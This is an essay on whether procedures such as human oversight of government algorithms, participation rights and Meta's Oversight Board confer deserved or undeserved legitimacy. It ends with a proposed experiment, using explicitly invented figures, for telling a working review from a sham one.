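People can accept a procedure that doesn't deserve it even when everyone involved is sincere. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Such policies typically let governments use algorithms for important decisions, provided a person oversees them.

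Green argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms effectively. They defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, and when they do override it, they often make the decision worse. Oversight therefore leaves in place the errors it was meant to correct. It also makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies can adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend. When something goes wrong, the caseworker who signed the decision is blamed instead of the officials who bought the program and the company that built it.

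Considerable experimental evidence supports the claim that people are poor overseers. Green's claim about legitimacy rests more on reasoning about the policies than on measurements of people's opinions. The 2026 court experiments by Chen and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence, because even a minimal human review made algorithmic decisions seem as fair as human ones. In the loan experiment, however, the bank gained nothing by having an employee check uncertain cases. Ineffective oversight can evidently confer legitimacy, but doesn't always.

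Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that its overseers can do what the agency expects of them. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. To gather such evidence, the housing office could give caseworkers the program's scores for old claims whose correct answers it knows. It could then count how many of the program's mistakes they catch. If they catch few, the office shouldn't tell claimants that a caseworker protects them from errors.

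### Whether participation justifies itself

Defenders of procedure can reply that participation is valuable even when it doesn't improve decisions. The legal philosopher Lawrence Solum argues this in detail in *Procedural Justice* (2004), against scholars who think a fair procedure is simply one that balances accuracy and cost well, perhaps with some allowance for people's preference for taking part.

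Solum begins with the fact that no affordable procedure avoids every error, so some people will have to live with final judgments that are wrong. A judgment is supposed to guide what people do afterwards, as well as license the use of force against them. A person who believes the court made a mistake therefore needs some reason to treat its judgment as binding. The court's good average record may not satisfy her, since she thinks hers is one of the cases it got wrong. Solum's answer is that she had a fair chance to take part. On this view, authority is legitimate only if the process gives people rights of meaningful participation, which requires notice, an opportunity to be heard, and a reasonable balance between cost and accuracy.

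This defence does not extend to sham procedures. Suppose the housing office invites a claimant to a hearing, records her statement and deletes it unread. She was given notice, but because nobody considered her statement, she took no part in the decision. The office therefore can't cite her participation as a reason for her to accept the refusal.

Those who treat participation as a taste have a harder time explaining what was wrong with the sham hearing. Suppose the refusal was correct, she enjoyed the hearing and she never learns the truth. The sham then caused no error, satisfied her taste and cost less than a real hearing. Solum can still say that the office denied her something it owed her. That is a good reason to prefer Solum's account, though a critic could answer that the only wrong was the lie.

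It helps to test that answer against an honest version, in which the office tells claimants that its decision is final but that an official will read their comments. The students in the 1990 experiment valued something similar. Solum's argument still wouldn't apply, because comments that arrive after a final decision can't affect it. Reading them may be considerate, but it gives the claimant no new reason to treat the refusal as binding.

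Green's sincere but ineffective caseworker is a harder case. The caseworker reads the claimant's statement and wants to get the answer right, so the claimant has been heard in an ordinary sense. But if the office knows that its caseworkers miss nearly all of the program's mistakes, and could train them to do better at little cost, the procedure fails Solum's requirement of a reasonable balance between cost and accuracy. On Solum's account, participation has value apart from accuracy, but it can't make up for indifference to accuracy.

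### A sound procedure without authority

Better procedures won't help if people deny that the decision-maker has any right to rule. Abiri argues that this is a common problem with AI. A system can be accurate, and it can be aligned, meaning that it safely pursues the goals its developers intended, without anyone having authorised those developers to choose the goals. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could therefore face a crisis of legitimacy. Abiri proposes three principles for regulation:

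- Integration: important rules for AI should come from bodies that people already accept as rule-makers, such as legislatures, public agencies or professional orders with public duties.
- Familiarity: the rules and the reasons for them should appear in forms that people in that country know how to use, such as a plain rulebook that keeps the same terms from year to year and a log of changes.
- Contestation: people should be able to challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer who can see the whole record, works to published deadlines, and can correct the result and prompt changes to the rule.

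The housing office would seem to satisfy integration, because it belongs to an elected city government. But if a software company decided how much weight to give a lodger's income, the claimant lost her benefit because of a rule made by people she could not vote out. Abiri's principle suggests that the city council should adopt such rules openly and give its reasons.

Abiri supports the principles mainly with legal and political theory, but also cites experimental evidence, including a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang. They found that following legal forms made policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even when the policy was online censorship and the law didn't protect rights. Legal forms had a smaller effect than voice, neutrality and respectful treatment. People can therefore come to accept policies that many would consider unjust because those policies follow orderly rules.

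Abiri recognises this danger and calls it "legitimacy-washing". But Abiri defines legitimacy as a belief held by the public, so a sham that fools everyone is legitimate by that definition. Abiri can object only that people may eventually see through it. To condemn a successful sham, Abiri would need a standard that doesn't depend on what people believe, such as Solum's.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who exercise power through automated systems have a duty to explain themselves well enough for a reasonable person to determine whether they are governing legitimately. They owe this explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person whose case they decided. A letter might explain to the claimant that she was refused because her lodger's income counted against her, but her neighbours still wouldn't know who approved the program, what it is for or who can stop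 it. An explanation that everyone believes still fails Lazar's test if it is false. People also may not accept a program after hearing a true explanation, since they may learn that nobody with proper authority approved it.

Some evidence suggests that people's relationship to an authority limits how much fair procedure increases their acceptance of its decisions. MacCoun describes a survey by Huo and colleagues of union members who had been in conflict with their supervisors. Those who thought the procedure fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision, except for people who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. This fits the relational account, since standing in a group matters less to people who don't feel they belong to it. Such people were relatively rare, however, and strong minority identity alone didn't remove the effect.

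Publicizing good procedures may not help either. In *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* (1993), the political scientist Jeffery Mondak reports an experiment that found no evidence that perceptions of procedural justice influenced the legitimacy of the US Supreme Court. MacCoun objects that Mondak could only tell people that the Court was scrupulous, and couldn't vary how it behaved. That weakens the experiment as a test of fair treatment, but makes it more like the situation of a company that announces a new review board to users who will never appear before it.

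### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a technology company to borrow the procedures of a court. It began hearing cases in 2020. Its members come from outside the company and publish reasoned opinions on whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. Meta must follow the Board's decision about the post but can reject its recommendations about policy.

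The Board has challenged the company's decisions. In 2021, it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that the company's rules didn't provide for an indefinite suspension, and the company then set a term of two years. The Board reported more than a million appeals that year and 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned the company. Because the Board chooses important and difficult cases, its overturn rate isn't a measure of how often Meta is wrong in general. Almost nobody who appeals gets a hearing, so most users can benefit only if the Board's opinions change how Meta treats people whose cases the Board doesn't hear.

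By Abiri's principles, the Board does well on familiarity, because people know what a court is and what its opinions look like. It offers real contestation, but only to a very small number of users. It fails on integration, since Meta created the Board, funds it and writes the rules the Board applies. Abiri concludes that such a body can make Meta's moderation of posts more legitimate, but can't justify Meta having that power. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who found that the Board had improved transparency but that its reliance on Meta limited its independence and access to data.

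Christina Pan and colleagues tested how users view bodies of this kind in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022). They showed moderation decisions to American Facebook users and randomly varied who had supposedly made each one: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Users thought expert panels more legitimate than either juries or algorithms, although earlier research had suggested that juries would do best because they are independent of the company and represent the people it governs. Whether users agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it.

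The result is encouraging for the Oversight Board, which resembles an expert panel. It is evidence against the idea that a company can gain authority simply by letting users decide cases. People may doubt that a random group of users knows enough, or may expect it to contain people they dislike. Participants only read about the juries, though, and serving on one might change a person's mind.

The experiment doesn't test integration, because all four bodies were deciding what could stay on a private platform. A better test would keep the rules, reviewers and decisions the same, and vary whether participants are told the rules came from the company, a regulator, a legislature or a citizens' assembly. If Abiri is right, users who disagree with a decision should find it more legitimate when a public body wrote the rule. If the source of the rule made little difference to them, Abiri's problem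 would matter more to political theorists than to users. That result wouldn't affect Lazar's argument, which concerns what the company owes people, not what they think of it.

### Telling a working review from a sham

MacCoun suggests that researchers can study undeserved acceptance without first settling what justice requires, by comparing what people believe a procedure does with what it actually does. If a procedure is supposed to catch mistakes, researchers can test whether acceptance rises when it corrects errors and falls when it doesn't. If claimants accept refusals just as readily after a useless review as after a good one, their acceptance is no evidence that the review works.

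The criterion works better for appeals, audits and human oversight than for courtesy, which can be worth having even if it corrects no mistakes. It also doesn't settle who should have the authority to make the rules. Even if Meta corrected every mistaken removal, a user could still object that a company wrote the rules.

An experiment could apply the criterion to a paid online job, such as transcribing handwritten forms. A program would decide who had worked accurately enough to earn a bonus, and the researchers would know the right answer in every case. Everyone the program refused could write a statement and receive either a working review or a sham. In the working review, a trained reviewer would read the statement and check the transcript, while a lottery would decide the outcome of the sham. Both would use the same form, take the same time and produce letters with the same wording.

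A sham that rejected everyone would be easy to recognise, and its victims would have an obvious reason to be unhappy. The lottery should therefore pay as many people as the real reviewer does. Suppose that the program refuses 1,000 workers, 200 of whom deserved the bonus, and that both kinds of review reverse 200 refusals (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| | Deserving workers paid | Undeserving workers paid | Errors remaining |
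|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 200 |
| **Working review** | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80 |
| **Sham review** | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 320 |

The sham review leaves more errors than no review at all, but 20 per cent of appeals succeed under both the sham and the working version, so an observer who knew only that rate couldn't tell them apart. Because the same number of workers win under each, a difference in average acceptance can't be due simply to more people getting paid.

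Before they learned the result of their review, a random half of the workers would see how it had performed in a test. They would read that it had corrected either 80 or 20 of every 100 wrongful refusals. Afterwards, all the workers would rate whether the final decision about them was rightful and whether they accepted it. The researchers could also offer them another job under the same program, and count how many took it. Average acceptance, from 1 to 7, might be:

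| | Test result hidden | Test result shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Working review** | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| **Sham review** | 4.2 | 3.1 |

If workers who had no review averaged 3.4, the sham review would have produced an undeserved gain of 4.2 − 3.4 = 0.8 points. Showing workers the test result would remove this gain and open a gap of 4.6 − 3.1 = 1.5 points between the two reviews. Acceptance would then meet the criterion, but only among workers who had seen the result. If all four averages stayed at 4.2, workers would be responding to the form of the review and not to its performance. The working review might also score higher than the sham when the test result was hidden, since workers who knew they had transcribed the forms correctly would lose more often under the sham.

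With about 350 workers in each version, the experiment could reliably detect whether the test result changed the gap between the two reviews by 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers would need to explain the deception at the end and pay everyone who had earned the bonus.

A public office shouldn't give a sham review to people who need help with their rent, but it could measure how well its real review works. It could mix invented claims containing known mistakes with the real ones, much as airports test their screeners with fake weapons. Every refusal letter could then include the share of these planted mistakes that caseworkers corrected. If several cities did this, researchers could compare them. By the criterion, claimants should accept refusals less readily in a city whose caseworkers correct 30 of every 100 planted mistakes than in one whose caseworkers correct 80.
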